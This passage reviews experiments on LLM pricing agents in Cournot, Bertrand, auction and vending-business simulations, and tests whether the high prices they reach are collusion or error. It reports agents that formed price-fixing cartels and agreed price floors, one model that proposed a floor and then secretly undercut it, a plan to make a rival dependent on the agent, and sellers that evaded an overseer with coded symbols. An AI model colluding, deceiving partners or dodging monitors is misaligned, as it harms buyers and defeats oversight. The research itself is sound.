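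GPT-4 controlled both firms in nine runs of 300 periods each. Over the last 50 periods, investment stayed fairly close to its Nash level, but output sometimes fell to half its Nash level. Average prices ranged from 110 percent to over 180 percent of the Nash price.

The paper's abstract overstates this result, reporting prices up to 200 percent above Nash (three times the Nash price). The main text reports prices up to 200 percent of Nash (twice the Nash price), and only this figure fits the reported averages.

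Even a doubled price has no score on the price-elevation index, because of the demand formula. In the two-firm market, the price is

P = 300 / Q

where Q is total output. Buyers spend $300 however much the firms make. A single owner could halve output, double the price, collect the same revenue and save on production, and could keep doing so without limit. No finite price therefore maximizes joint profit. Deshpande and Jacobson state the elasticity behind this formula, −1, and their Nash figures confirm it. With two equal firms, only that value makes the equilibrium price twice the unit cost.

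Joint profit has an upper limit, so profits allow a rough comparison. The two firms earn $120 together at Nash and could approach $300 by selling almost nothing at a very high price. With full investment, a price 10 percent above Nash yields about 8 percent of the possible $180 gain, and a price 80 percent above Nash yields about 37 percent.

Fish and colleagues' GPT-4 agents are the nearest comparison, because Deshpande and Jacobson adapted their prompt. With the undercutting prompt, the price setters charged 15 percent more than the Nash price and captured 55 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would earn. The quantity setters could therefore look much more collusive than these price setters when judged by price, but less collusive by profit.

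Neither measure shows which game is more collusive. In the logit market, joint profit starts to fall once the price is 31 percent above the Nash price, so a cartel maximizing joint profit would never double the price. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market, firms can keep gaining from higher prices, but they can capture the last part of the extra profit only by cutting output to almost nothing.

Deshpande and Jacobson's demand formula also removes a usual difference between Cournot and Bertrand games. In Lin and colleagues' market, if one firm cuts its output by 10 units, its rival profits most by adding 5, which undoes half the cut. In Deshpande and Jacobson's market, if one firm cuts its output from 150 to 75, the rival's most profitable output also falls, to about 137. One firm's cut therefore gives its rival a reason to cut too, much as a price increase in a Bertrand game gives the rival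 a reason to raise its own price. GPT-4's high prices in this market therefore don't show that it would hold back output in a more typical Cournot market.

### A prompt that contains the Nash output

In Deshpande and Jacobson's prompt, each firm reads that it made about 150 units last time, at a price of $1. These are the Nash output and price, although they aren't labeled as such. The agents therefore reached high prices by moving away from a competitive starting point, not by sticking to an opening guess.

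The same sentence weakens one of the paper's competence tests. When GPT-4 faced a program that always chose the Nash output and investment, it settled on the Nash choices in all three runs. Deshpande and Jacobson take this as evidence that GPT-4 understood the market and could have competed against its own copy. But GPT-4 could have reached the right output by returning to the number in the prompt. The prompt also gives the maximum investment, which was nearly always the best choice, so good investment decisions don't show that the model could work out the best output.

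Other runs included a program that always chose the most profitable reply to the other firms' previous output. In three duopoly runs against GPT-4, average prices were within 1 percent of the Nash level. In the six-firm market, replacing the largest LLM firm with such a program kept average prices within 5 percent of the Nash level, and replacing the two largest brought them to about that level.

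A short-sighted rival had a weaker effect in Keppo and colleagues' price-setting market, where prices stayed above Nash, than in Deshpande and Jacobson's quantity-setting duopoly. The payoffs can explain this difference even if LLM agents approach both games the same way. Pricing above Nash can be profitable against such a rival in the logit duopoly, but in Deshpande and Jacobson's duopoly, a firm that knows its rival will always choose the best reply earns most by producing exactly the Nash quantity.

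### The same agent with identical goods

The closest controlled evidence on how the market game affects results compares two price-setting markets. Bichler and colleagues ran each of two interfaces in both the logit duopoly and the market for identical goods. The table gives average price elevation, on a scale from the Nash price to the monopoly price in the logit market and from cost to the monopoly price in the market for identical goods.

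| Interface | Logit demand | Identical goods |
|---|---|---|
| Full history, rival's prices visible, a new price every period | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| Summary, rival's prices hidden, new probabilities every 50 periods | 0.13 | 0.05 |

For the agents with full histories, price elevation was lower with identical goods but still high. Some fall would be expected in theory, since undercutting is more tempting when goods are identical. The high prices therefore did not depend on product differentiation protecting each firm from its rival.

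The two markets differed in other ways. The prompt gives the highest price any customer would pay, and with identical goods that is also the monopoly price. An agent could therefore read the most profitable joint price in its instructions, which may have kept prices high. Bichler and colleagues also multiplied the displayed amounts by 20 in this market, and the agents with summaries had histories of different lengths in the two markets. The gaps of 0.12 and 0.08 therefore only approximate the effect of demand.

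Even so, the interface had a much larger effect than demand in these tests. Changing it lowered elevation by about 0.8 in both markets. If agents are as sensitive to the interface when they set quantities, differences between two studies' interfaces could easily hide any effect of having agents set prices rather than quantities.

High prices also harm the economy differently in the two markets. With identical goods, every buyer still buys at the monopoly price, so a price increase transfers money from buyers to firms and destroys no value. In the logit market, some buyers leave when prices rise, and the high-price agents destroyed 12.9 percent of the total value that the market would produce at the Nash equilibrium. A Cournot market also loses sales when firms restrict output. Comparing consumer surplus across studies therefore mixes the effect of the agents' choices with that of the demand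 formula.

### Other differences between the studies

The table sets two of the main price-setting studies beside the Cournot studies. Almost every row contains a difference that could affect the result.

| Design choice | Fish and colleagues | Keppo and colleagues | Lin and colleagues; Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | One price | One price | Two quantities | One quantity and one investment |
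| Models | GPT-4; later GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek; GPT-5-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-3.5; later a range of models from several companies | GPT-4 |
| Firms | 2 in the main tests | 2 to 5 | 2 | 2, 5 or 6 |
| Goal in the prompt | Long-run profit | Discounted profit, with a stated discount factor | Long-run profit in Lin and colleagues' prompt | Maximum profit |
| Length | 300 periods | Up to 1,000 periods | 50 rounds in Lin and colleagues' runs | 300 periods in LLM-only markets |
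| History | Up to 100 periods, with the rival's price | Up to 100 periods, with the rival's price | 15 or 30 rounds, with market shares | All past periods, with total output |
| Demand | Logit | Logit | Linear, two goods | Total spending is constant |
| Main measure | Price and profit | Price relative to Nash | Market division; also consumer surplus in Lin and colleagues' later version | Output, price and profit relative to Nash |

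Run length could matter a great deal. Keppo and colleagues' patient duopolies took 195 periods on average to settle, almost four times the length of Lin and colleagues' whole 50-round run. If agents need time to reach a stable high price, a 50-round run would make quantity setting look more competitive than it eventually becomes. In a longer run, however, an agent could also find it profitable to compete for the market it left.

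Information about rivals differs less between the two games than the table suggests. In a duopoly, an agent that knows total output can subtract its own to find its rival's. But Yao and colleagues' agents behaved differently when they saw only a total, and among people, extra information about rivals affected quantity setters more than price setters. The gap between the games might change with what agents see, so researchers comparing the games would need to test more than one information setting.

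The number of goods also matters. Two firms that both sell two goods can each give up one market in return for the other, which lets them coordinate without agreeing on a shared price. Firms that sell only one good don't have this option. Researchers could separate this effect from the effect of setting quantities by running Lin and colleagues' market with one good, or by letting price-setting firms compete in two goods.

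Lee lists several of the same obstacles to comparing Lee's price-setting experiment with Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot market. Lee's markets had four firms with equal costs, while the Cournot market had two firms with unequal costs. Lee also measured prices and profits rather than market division.

### Conclusions that hold in both games

We can't tell from the available evidence whether price setting or quantity setting encourages more collusion among LLM agents, but quantity setting doesn't guarantee competitive prices. GPT-4 kept average prices above the Nash level in all nine of Deshpande and Jacobson's duopoly runs, and one pair of GPT-4.1 agents came close to the monopoly price in Lin and colleagues' very different market. The evidence for newer models is weaker, because Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues report widespread market division but profits that seem to be below the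 Nash level.

LLM agents also differ from people in larger markets. Human quantity setters generally stopped colluding once there were four firms. Deshpande and Jacobson's LLM agents kept average prices 12 to 32 percent above Nash with five firms, and up to 15 percent above with six. Keppo and colleagues' five price setters also stayed above their own Nash price. In both games, the highest average prices came from markets with two or three firms, but the lowest two-firm Cournot average was only 10 percent above Nash, so the ranges for smaller and larger markets overlap. Deshpande and Jacobson also gave the firms in larger markets unequal sizes and ran each LLM-only market only three times, so they can't isolate the effect of adding firms.

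In the five-firm market, the four larger firms restricted output while the smallest produced more than its Nash quantity and earned more than twice its Nash profit. This resembles the price-setting markets in which one firm kept its price high and a cheaper rival took the sales. In either game, a firm can benefit from other firms' restraint without contributing to it, so high prices don't show that every agent is cooperating.

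Mixing different models did not reliably prevent collusion in either game. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' Cournot markets, mixed pairs averaged 3.22 on the collusion score, compared with 2.98 for pairs of the same model. Lee found that mixing lowered prices but had no clear overall effect on firms' profits. The collusion score can't be used to tell whether buyers in the Cournot markets also gained.

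Changing the payoffs worked better than a written warning in both games. When Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues added a ban on collusion to the prompt, the average score hardly moved, from 3.10 to 3.02. When a program monitored the market and could warn, fine or suspend firms, the score fell to 1.82. With the profit prompt, Garra's price setters also moved closer to Nash when an expected penalty reduced their profits than when the prompt only mentioned a regulator. The Cournot fines depended on market shares and specialization, which also determined the score, so agents had a direct incentive to lower it. The fines may have stopped the firms from dividing the market but not lowered prices for buyers.

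## Auctions, messaging and simulated businesses, compared across studies

In the price-setting and quantity-setting experiments, a formula that turns prices into sales takes the place of buyers. In an auction, buyers can be agents too, and they can refuse to pay what sellers ask. Some experimenters also let sellers write to one another, and simulated businesses add suppliers, stock and a bank account. These additions make the markets more like real trade, but often make the competitive price harder to determine.

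### Why people usually find the competitive price

In a double auction, a trade happens when a buyer's bid meets a seller's ask. Most major stock exchanges work this way. LLM researchers have copied a laboratory market that the economist Vernon Smith described in 1962. It has 11 buyers and 11 sellers, who can each trade one unit per round. Every buyer has a private maximum price and every seller has a private cost. Both the maximum prices and the costs run from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents. Six buyers and six sellers are willing to trade at $2, so theory predicts six trades at that price.

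No trader knows this, but the traders who are left out push the price towards $2. At $2.40, seven sellers would gain from a sale but only four buyers would gain from a purchase. The sellers without a buyer can still profit at a lower price, so they lower their asks. Below $2, buyers without a seller likewise raise their bids. Struski and colleagues give Smith's figures for one such market, in which the average price rose from $1.80 in the first round to $2.03 in the fifth. Dispersion, the standard deviation of trade prices around $2 as a percentage of $2, fell from 11.8% to 3.5%.

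### Two tests with LLM traders

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, used GPT-4 for all 22 traders, apparently in a single five-round session. They conclude that LLMs could not reach equilibrium, but their results look closer to it than that suggests. The average price was between $2.02 and $2.20 in every round, near the equilibrium price of $2, and the agents made 29 of the 30 predicted trades, one more than Smith's human traders. In the last round, the agents' average price was as close to $2 as the human traders' was.

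Jia and Yuan base their conclusion on a "coefficient of convergence", which was 4.17 in the first round, 20.00 in the second and 2.67 in the fifth. Each value is within a cent of the average price minus $2, expressed in cents. A measure calculated this way would give a perfect score of zero to one trade at $1 and another at $3. It therefore can't show whether individual prices converged, and it isn't comparable with Smith's dispersion figures.

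Struski and colleagues used Smith's measure and ran three newer models ten times each. In the table, efficiency is the share of possible gains from trade that the traders achieved.

| Traders | Trades, round 5 | Average price, round 5 | Dispersion, round 1 | Dispersion, round 5 | Efficiency, round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Smith) | 6 | $2.03 | 11.8 | 3.5 | – |
| GPT-4 (Jia and Yuan) | 6 | $2.02 | – | – | – |
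| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.2 | $2.13 | 27.6 | 11.7 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5 | $1.82 | 20.1 | 15.6 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.1 | $2.24 | 24.7 | 28.1 | 0.72 |

Only GPT-5.4 mini, the smallest of the three, showed the human pattern of shrinking price dispersion, and even in the fifth round its prices were about as dispersed as people's were in the first. The two larger models failed to show this pattern for different reasons. GPT-5.4 traders mostly improved on the best offer one cent at a time and waited for the gap between bid and ask to close, so they made only 2.2 to 3.8 trades per round. Gemini traders accepted offers when the gap was still about 50 cents, so they traded more often, but at scattered prices.

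The rules of the two experiments could explain part of the difference in trading volume. Jia and Yuan's program matched any posted prices that crossed and ended a round only after three reminders had brought no new offers. Struski and colleagues' program rejected any offer that did not improve on the best one so far, and it allowed at most 300 turns per round. Closing a $1 gap one cent at a time takes 100 of those turns. Struski and colleagues accept that a higher limit might have produced more trades, but they argue that slow convergence is itself a failure because traders miss gains in the meantime. The turn limit doesn't explain why Gemini's prices stayed so scattered.

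The studies also differ in their models, the number of runs and the record shown to traders, and neither tested the same model under both sets of rules. But their findings conflict less than their conclusions. Jia and Yuan found average prices near $2 and did not measure dispersion comparably. Struski and colleagues found wide dispersion, with partial convergence for one of three models.

The GPT-5.4 mini markets also show how prices can look collusive when sellers aren't colluding. Average prices were 13 to 33 cents above the competitive level in every round, although sellers could not message each other privately. Over 90 percent of sellers' improvements on the best ask were one-cent moves, while nearly 40 percent of buyers' improvements on the best bid were larger than 25 cents. Buyers conceded faster than sellers, which would raise prices even if no sellers were cooperating.

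Opening offers mattered here, as they did in the pricing games. When one side of a GPT-5.4 market made the first offer, the other side almost always opened at its own limit, the price at which it would earn nothing.

### Sellers who can write to each other

In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers message each other. Five sellers had a cost of $80 per lot of metal, and five buyers valued each lot at $100. Each agent could trade one lot per round for 30 rounds. At the end of each round, the program matched the highest bids with the lowest asks and set each trade price halfway between the matched bid and ask. The main comparison used GPT-4.1 for every agent, with ten sessions with seller messaging and ten without.

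When sellers could send messages, they asked for higher prices and their asks grew closer together. An LLM judge that read their reasoning, but not the messages, also found more signs of coordination. The sellers nevertheless earned less. The last column of the table shows profit divided by the average margin over cost, a rough estimate of how many of the 150 possible lots were sold.

| Sellers and setting | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit | Lots sold (estimate) |
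|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, no messages | $87.71 | $613 | 79 |
| GPT-4.1, messages | $90.52 | $451 | 43 |
| As above, with an overseer | $86.24 | $365 | 58 |
| As above, with pressure from the chief executive | $96.26 | $378 | 23 |
| As above, with both | $96.16 | $450 | 28 |
| GPT-4.1, messages, mixed buyers | $91.44 | $603 | 53 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, messages, mixed buyers | $88.63 | $536 | 62 |
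| Both models, messages, mixed buyers | $89.37 | $638 | 68 |

The estimates suggest that coordination didn't pay because sellers that could exchange messages held out for prices that buyers often refused. Each unsold lot cost the two sides a combined $20, and these missed trades did far more damage than the higher price. With 43 lots traded, buyers and sellers together gained about $860 of a possible $3,000.

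The evidence for this pattern is modest. The 95 percent confidence intervals overlap for both trade price and profit. One comparison also goes against the pattern, since GPT-4.1 sellers coordinated more and earned more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet sellers, although those intervals overlap too. Sellers' profits also seem to depend on which model the buyers use. With messages allowed, GPT-4.1 sellers earned $451 from GPT-4.1 buyers and $603 when some of the buyers ran on Claude, a gap almost as large as the one between sessions with and without messages.

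Agrawal and colleagues then put sellers under pressure. In one version, the chief executive told them in a message that the company was tracking the average price of completed trades and would decommission agents with poor margins. Prices rose to $96.26 and sales roughly halved. Agents that sold little at a high price were arguably doing what the chief executive asked, since they were judged on the average price of a trade and not on total profit.

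In another version, an overseer read the sellers' messages and could limit them to five characters. The average price fell to $86.24, although some sellers kept trying to coordinate with single symbols such as a downward arrow. With both the overseer and the chief executive's message, the price was almost the same as with the message alone.

### A market in which undercutting doesn't pay

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, points out a more basic problem with this market. No seller gains by undercutting, because each trader can trade only one lot per round. If all five sellers are trading at $97, a seller that drops its price to $96 still sells one lot and earns less. In Smith's market, some sellers have no buyer whenever the price is above $2, so they have a reason to undercut. Here, there are five buyers for the five sellers at every price between $80 and $100, so every seller has a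 buyer.

Any price in that range is therefore competitive. Agrawal and colleagues use $90 as the benchmark because it is the midpoint, but a price above $90 is not by itself a sign of collusion. The opening offers may also have steered agents towards $90. To reduce random variation, the researchers started each session with bids between $80 and $85 and asks between $95 and $100, and the midpoints of those two ranges average $90.

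A seller that can't find a buyer gains by asking for less, and the low sales suggest that sellers often couldn't find one. But a seller that lowers its price for this reason is bargaining with buyers, not taking a sale from another seller. Adding a sixth seller would restore competition. At any price above $80, one seller would have no buyer, so the competitive price would be $80, and researchers could measure price elevation relative to it.

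Cahyono ran five sessions of this market with GPT-6-Luna, a newer OpenAI model, with the messages between sellers and the pressure to keep margins high. All five sellers asked the same price in every round. Trades were between $86.68 and $90.50 in four sessions and at $97.13 in the other. After 20 rounds, Cahyono continued each session in several versions, one of which removed the pressure and wiped the sellers' memory and messages. The price stayed the same in every version for the next ten rounds. Sellers with no memory read the public record of trades and matched the last price, so a shared price can persist in this market even when no seller remembers an agreement.

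### First-price auctions and how often sellers talk

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Because the bidders are buyers, collusion means bidding too low. If two bidders both value an item at $10 and know it, each has a reason to outbid the other until the price is close to $10. If they colluded, they could keep bids at $4, but each could then win by bidding a cent more. Fish and colleagues ran repeated first-price auctions alongside their pricing experiments and report that their pricing results extend to the auctions. This is some evidence that the agents' restraint doesn't depend on the logit demand formula or on the agents being sellers.

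Agents with a chat channel coordinated more openly in *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Nothing in the prompt suggested collusion, but all the models used the channel to agree on price floors. They also took turns at the profitable trades, which is much easier to arrange when agents can talk.

These studies compare a permanent communication channel with no channel, but real competitors might meet only occasionally. *Bertrand_AI* (Jun Yeong Lee, 2026), a dataset from a pricing experiment with three sellers, covers six communication frequencies. The experiment uses LLM agents in place of the people in an earlier one by Lee and Hoffman. Each frequency has 20 groups made up of Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 20 made up of three copies of Gemini. Each of the 240 groups played 30 rounds.

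The published description contains no results, but the data could show whether occasional conversation keeps prices as high as constant contact does. The data also include every message and a one-sentence reason for every price, so researchers could check whether prices change right after sellers talk. They are less suited to measuring the effect of mixing models, because no group consists only of Claude or only of GPT-4o. A difference between the mixed and Gemini groups could come from the mixture or from Claude and GPT-4o themselves.

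### Price floors in a pricing game

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a Bertrand game in which three to eight agents paid the same wholesale price and each tried to maximize its own profit. With a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on price floors by round 3. One wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without any direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board, which Anthropic also counts as collusion.

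The agreed price floors are much stronger evidence of collusion than the matching prices. Sellers of identical goods would also charge the same price under full competition, at or just above the wholesale price of 10. Matching prices could distinguish collusion from competition only by their level, which Anthropic's description of the game doesn't include.

Matching prices could also come from using copies of one model, which often make the same choice independently. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch of a software project the same name. Messages did not always lead to cooperation. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with communication, the agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered their rewards.

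### What a simulated business adds

Vending-Bench, a test from the AI safety company Andon Labs, has agents run a whole business. In the second version, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, one agent manages a vending machine for a simulated year. It orders stock, sets prices, pays daily fees and negotiates with suppliers, some of which try to exploit it. According to TechFeed, a run starts with $500 and takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the score is the final bank balance.

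In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. The agents in a July 2026 contest knew their competitors were AIs, but pseudonyms hid which models they were. GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Claude Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with about $3,200.

According to Reece (2026), which summarizes a TechCrunch report, Sol tried to fix prices in this contest. All three agents were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14. A study that counted only agreements would record a cartel and miss that Sol undercut the others by a cent, which price data would show.

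Other models have also tried to fix prices in the Arena. Futurism reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel there. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* says that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it played against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally likely to form cartels, a gap at least that large would still occur about one time in ten. Andon Labs notes that Fable 5 dealt with other agents much more overall, so it may have had more opportunities to collude.

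The richer setting reveals tactics that are impossible in a pricing game, where each agent decides only its own price. In one case, Fable 5 planned to make a competitor dependent on it for wholesale stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. Agents that can pay one another could also compensate a rival for selling less, which might help unequal firms stick to an agreement.

The drawback of this realism is that the published accounts provide no Nash price or joint-profit price. Sol's proposed floor of $2.15 was 43 percent above the wholesale cost. The Nash price in the usual logit duopoly is 47 percent above cost, so the markup alone doesn't show that Sol proposed a cartel price. Whether $2.15 was high depends on how the simulated customers responded to prices and on the machines' other costs.

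Final balances can't fill this gap, because they also reflect how well an agent bargained with suppliers and managed its stock. The single-machine test can't serve as a monopoly benchmark either. Opus 5 averaged $11,182 over five solo runs, but the three machines in the July contest ended with about $17,600 combined, so total demand may have been different. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) mistakenly reports $11,182 as Opus 5's result in the contest.

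Struski and colleagues object more broadly that business benchmarks depend on very specific design decisions and may not generalize. Many of those decisions could affect collusion in the Arena, from the wording of the emails to the number of machines on the street. With so many features and few published runs, an observer can learn that a model is willing to propose a price floor, but not which part of the environment led it to do so.

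### Evidence from real sales

LLM agents already set some real prices. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, where agents decide what to stock and what to charge. Anthropic, which hosted one of these shops, presents it as a test of whether an AI can run a small business. Machines in separate offices don't compete for the same customers, so they can show how an agent treats real buyers and suppliers, but not whether it would collude with a rival.

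AI agents completed 186 real deals worth more than $4,000 in an Anthropic trial, according to Roya News' *AI systems acting as agents successfully complete real financial transactions among themselves*. Anthropic found that more advanced models got better results, and that the agents' initial instructions had little or no effect on whether a sale took place. The finding about instructions is compatible with the large effects of wording in pricing experiments, because those experiments measure the price that competing sellers maintain over hundreds of periods, not whether two agents close a deal.

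Larger field studies can measure how pricing software affects margins, as Assad and colleagues did at German petrol stations. But researchers who study real markets usually have to estimate costs and demand, so their competitive benchmark is uncertain. They seldom see the software, let alone its prompt, and stations that adopt it may differ from those that don't. They also can't rerun the same market with one instruction changed. Field data can therefore show that prices rose after firms adopted AI pricing, but can rarely show which feature of the agents or their environment was responsible.

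## Tests of whether high prices are collusion or error

In a simulated market, researchers know the costs and the demand formula, so they can measure how far a price is above the Nash equilibrium price. They still have to find out why it is high. The firms may keep prices high because each expects the other to punish a cut, which is tacit collusion. They may have failed to find a price that would earn them more. They may have started with high prices and lowered them too slowly to finish before the run ended. Or they may have anchored on a number in the prompt, such as the most a customer would pay.

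Each explanation can be tested, and more than one can be true of the same market. If punishment keeps prices high, rivals should respond to a firm's price cut in a way that makes the cut unprofitable. An agent that can't find the best price should also misprice when it has no rival, or when its rival never reacts. If adjustment is slow, longer runs should end at different prices than shorter ones. If agents are anchoring, prices should move when the experimenter changes a number that doesn't affect profit.

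### Prices above the joint-profit price

Firms collude to earn more, so a price above the one that maximizes their joint profit suggests error. Keppo and colleagues' patient GPT-5-mini pairs charged $2.31 on average, a price at which each firm earns about $24 per 100 potential buyers. If one firm cut its price to $2.10 and the other matched it, each would earn about $31.50. The fear that its rival would match a price cut therefore gives neither firm a reason to keep its price that high.

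In theory, a harsher threat could sustain $2.31. If any price cut led to Nash prices forever, a discount factor of about 0.94 would be enough, and the prompt stated 0.95. But firms that could coordinate on this threat would earn 40 percent more by using it to sustain the joint-profit price. Prices this high are therefore evidence against successful collusion, though they don't rule out an attempt.

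### Can the agent find the best price?

Before running their duopolies, Fish and colleagues had five models from 2023 set prices for a firm with no competitor, in three runs of 300 periods each. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in every run and earned 99 percent of the maximum profit in 96 percent of the periods after the first 100. Anthropic's Claude Instant also settled on a price in every run, but it was never the monopoly price, so a steady price doesn't show that an agent has found the best one.

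The interface affected the result too. In a later test, GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs when it could read its own notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the program erased them after each period.

Passing this test rules out general incompetence, but a lone seller has an easier problem than a duopolist, whose sales also depend on a rival's changing price. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) used a harder test, which placed one agent in the usual logit duopoly against a rival fixed at the joint-profit price. The most profitable reply is $1.66. Because the rival can't retaliate, an agent that charges more is making a mistake.

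gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, found that reply. Qwen3-32B earned only 68 percent of the available profit, and in many sessions it simply matched its rival's price. Two agents with that habit could look like a cartel even though neither was deterring the other. Fish and colleagues did not give GPT-4 this test.

### Nash output against programs, restraint against a copy

*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* bases its case for collusion on a similar comparison. GPT-4 produced the Nash quantity against a fixed program and a best-replying one, but produced less against a copy of itself. Deshpande and Jacobson infer that GPT-4 can optimize, so it must hold back against a copy because it understands that low output is profitable and that expanding might provoke a response. They add that GPT-4's investment choices, which affect only its own costs, were closer to optimal than its output.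 In larger markets, small firms produced about the Nash quantity or more, which does count against a fixed habit of producing too little.

The comparison still doesn't rule out error, partly because the prompt contained the Nash output. Both programs also kept the market near Nash, so the tests didn't show whether GPT-4 would find the best reply to a rival that had cut its output, which is the problem two GPT-4 agents face.

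Suppose each firm has halved its output to 75 units. The price doubles to $2 and each firm earns $97.50 after investment, compared with $60 at Nash. Either firm's best reply would be to produce about 137 units and earn $110, only 13 percent more. An agent that has just seen its profit rise by more than 60 percent might stop searching before it finds this improvement. An agent that colludes because it fears retaliation would also stay at 75 units. Replacing the rival with a program that always produces 75 units would separate the two explanations, because an agent that optimizes should expand against a rival that can't respond.

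### Implanted worries about price wars

Fish and colleagues tested whether agents' notes about price wars affect their prices. Before each of periods 2 to 13 in the 42 original GPT-4 runs, they replaced one agent's plans with a sentence from another run and erased its insights. They used three sentences, each advising against sharp price drops or constant undercutting because of the risk of a price war. Repeating this for each sentence and each of the two agents gave 3,024 new prices to compare with the originals.

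The new prices were 3.9 cents higher on average, or about 0.09 on the price-elevation index. The rise was 5.8 cents with the undercutting prompt and 2.0 cents with the profit prompt. Fish and colleagues take the smaller rise as a sign that the profit prompt already inclines agents to avoid price wars.

Erasing the insights could have changed prices by itself, but the researchers erased them in the same way in both treatments. When the implanted sentences recommended undercutting, prices fell by 3.8 cents. The gap of nearly 8 cents between the two treatments must therefore come from the sentences.

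This is good evidence that the text affects the price, but weaker evidence that agents expect competitors to punish price cuts. The implanted sentences contain advice as well as a reason for it, so an agent could follow the advice without expecting any retaliation. A better test would implant only a statement that the competitor usually matches price cuts, or that it usually ignores them. The experiment also measured one price at a time, early in the run, so it can't show how much of the final price elevation comes from expecting retaliation. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in GPT-4's original plans mentioned a price war.

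### What happens after a price cut

To look for punishment in the price data, Fish and colleagues estimated how each firm's price depended on both firms' prices in the previous period. With the profit prompt, when a rival's price was 10 cents lower, the firm's price in the next period was about 1 cent lower. With the undercutting prompt, it was 0.2 cents lower. Each firm's price also depended on its own previous price, so these responses faded over several periods. They describe the pattern as consistent with reward and punishment, and as stronger under the profit prompt, which produced higher prices.

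If a model lowers its price after a rival does in ordinary play, that doesn't establish that it is punishing the rival, because a firm with no interest in punishment does the same. Near the Nash price in this market, a firm that maximizes only its current profit responds to a 10-cent cut with a cut of about 4 cents. Tran and Yu gave gpt-oss-20b the same profit prompt but told it that future profit didn't count. It priced close to Nash and had no reason to punish, yet its estimated response was 2.1 cents per 10 cents, twice GPT-4's.

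Tran and Yu instead forced price cuts. They copied a market mid-run, including both agents' histories and notes, and made one firm in one copy charge 10 percent less for a single period. They then compared the other firm's next price in the two copies, using the same random seeds to minimize other differences. A response of 1 means that the other firm matched the full cut. A firm that maximizes only current profit would have a response between 0.29 and 0.44 for most of the prices tested, so only a higher response could indicate punishment.

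The method detected punishment by Q-learning programs, which were already known to punish. When a rival undercut them, they cut their own prices by 1.3 times as much, and undercutting lost money. But they also cut their prices after a rival raised its price, so they seem to react to any departure from the usual pattern, not only to undercutting.

What agents write about price wars can differ from how they respond to price cuts, so their written reasoning can't replace a test of their responses.

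### One prompted model that retaliates

Tran and Yu tested nine LLM pricing agents without training them or telling them to punish price cuts, and only GPT-5.2 punished. It ran with Fish and colleagues' profit prompt and notes files in eight markets of 100 periods. When one firm was forced to cut its price by 10 percent, the other firm's average response was 1.01, where 1 is an exact match. A firm maximizing current profit would have a response of 0.37. When the prompt told GPT-5.2 to consider only current profit, it set the Nash price and its response fell to 0.45.

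A further test by Tran and Yu examined whether GPT-5.2 matched price cuts strategically or out of habit. They rebuilt a high-price market with the same prices, history and notes, including a written plan to match price cuts, and changed only the goal, from long-run to current profit. The response fell from full matching to 0.40 of the cut, about what current profit alone would justify, so GPT-5.2 followed the plan only when future profit counted. This is the best available evidence of tacit collusion by an LLM that nobody trained or told to punish, though it rests on four forced cuts in one market, which the researchers chose because its prices were high. Across all eight markets, the effect of a 10 percent cut on the cheating firm's profit was too uncertain to show that cheating was unprofitable.

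Retaliation didn't reliably produce a cartel either. Only two of the eight markets settled between the Nash and joint-profit prices with profits close to the monopoly level. In another, both firms planned to match price cuts, and they coordinated on a price of about $2.56 that left both worse off, with profits 39 percent below the Nash level.

Prices in two other markets were still falling when the runs ended. The index averaged 1.23 over periods 51 to 100, whereas Fish and colleagues' own GPT-5.2 markets averaged 0.70 at the end of 300 periods. These are separate sets of runs, but the gap suggests that prices in shorter experiments are elevated partly because they start high and adjust slowly.

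### What training teaches

Tran and Yu also trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open-weight model, by reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat choices that earned a high profit. They varied the rival it trained against, then paired each trained agent with a copy of itself. The table shows the first training run for each rival.

| Rival in training | Price index | Profit index | Response to a 10% cut |
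|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 13.12 | −1.69 | 0.00 |
| A copy of itself | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| A program that copies the agent's last price | 1.17 | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| A program that often undercuts | 1.16 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

Prices and profits don't distinguish the last two pairs, since both charged about $2, twice their cost, and earned almost the full monopoly profit. But the agent that trained against the copying program had learned only that its rival would copy its cuts. That rival never cut first, so the agent never learned to respond to a cut, and either firm in its pair could have profited by undercutting the other. The agent that trained against the undercutting program had learned to match cuts, so its copies could punish each other for undercutting.

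Even that punishment was weak. Small price cuts of up to 5 percent were profitable even though the rival matched them, partly because the pair was charging more than the price that maximizes joint profit. Cuts of 20 percent lost money. Tran and Yu repeated this training nine times. In four of these repeats, the trained pairs kept prices high and made a 10 percent cut unprofitable. In two others, the copies undercut each other until prices collapsed.

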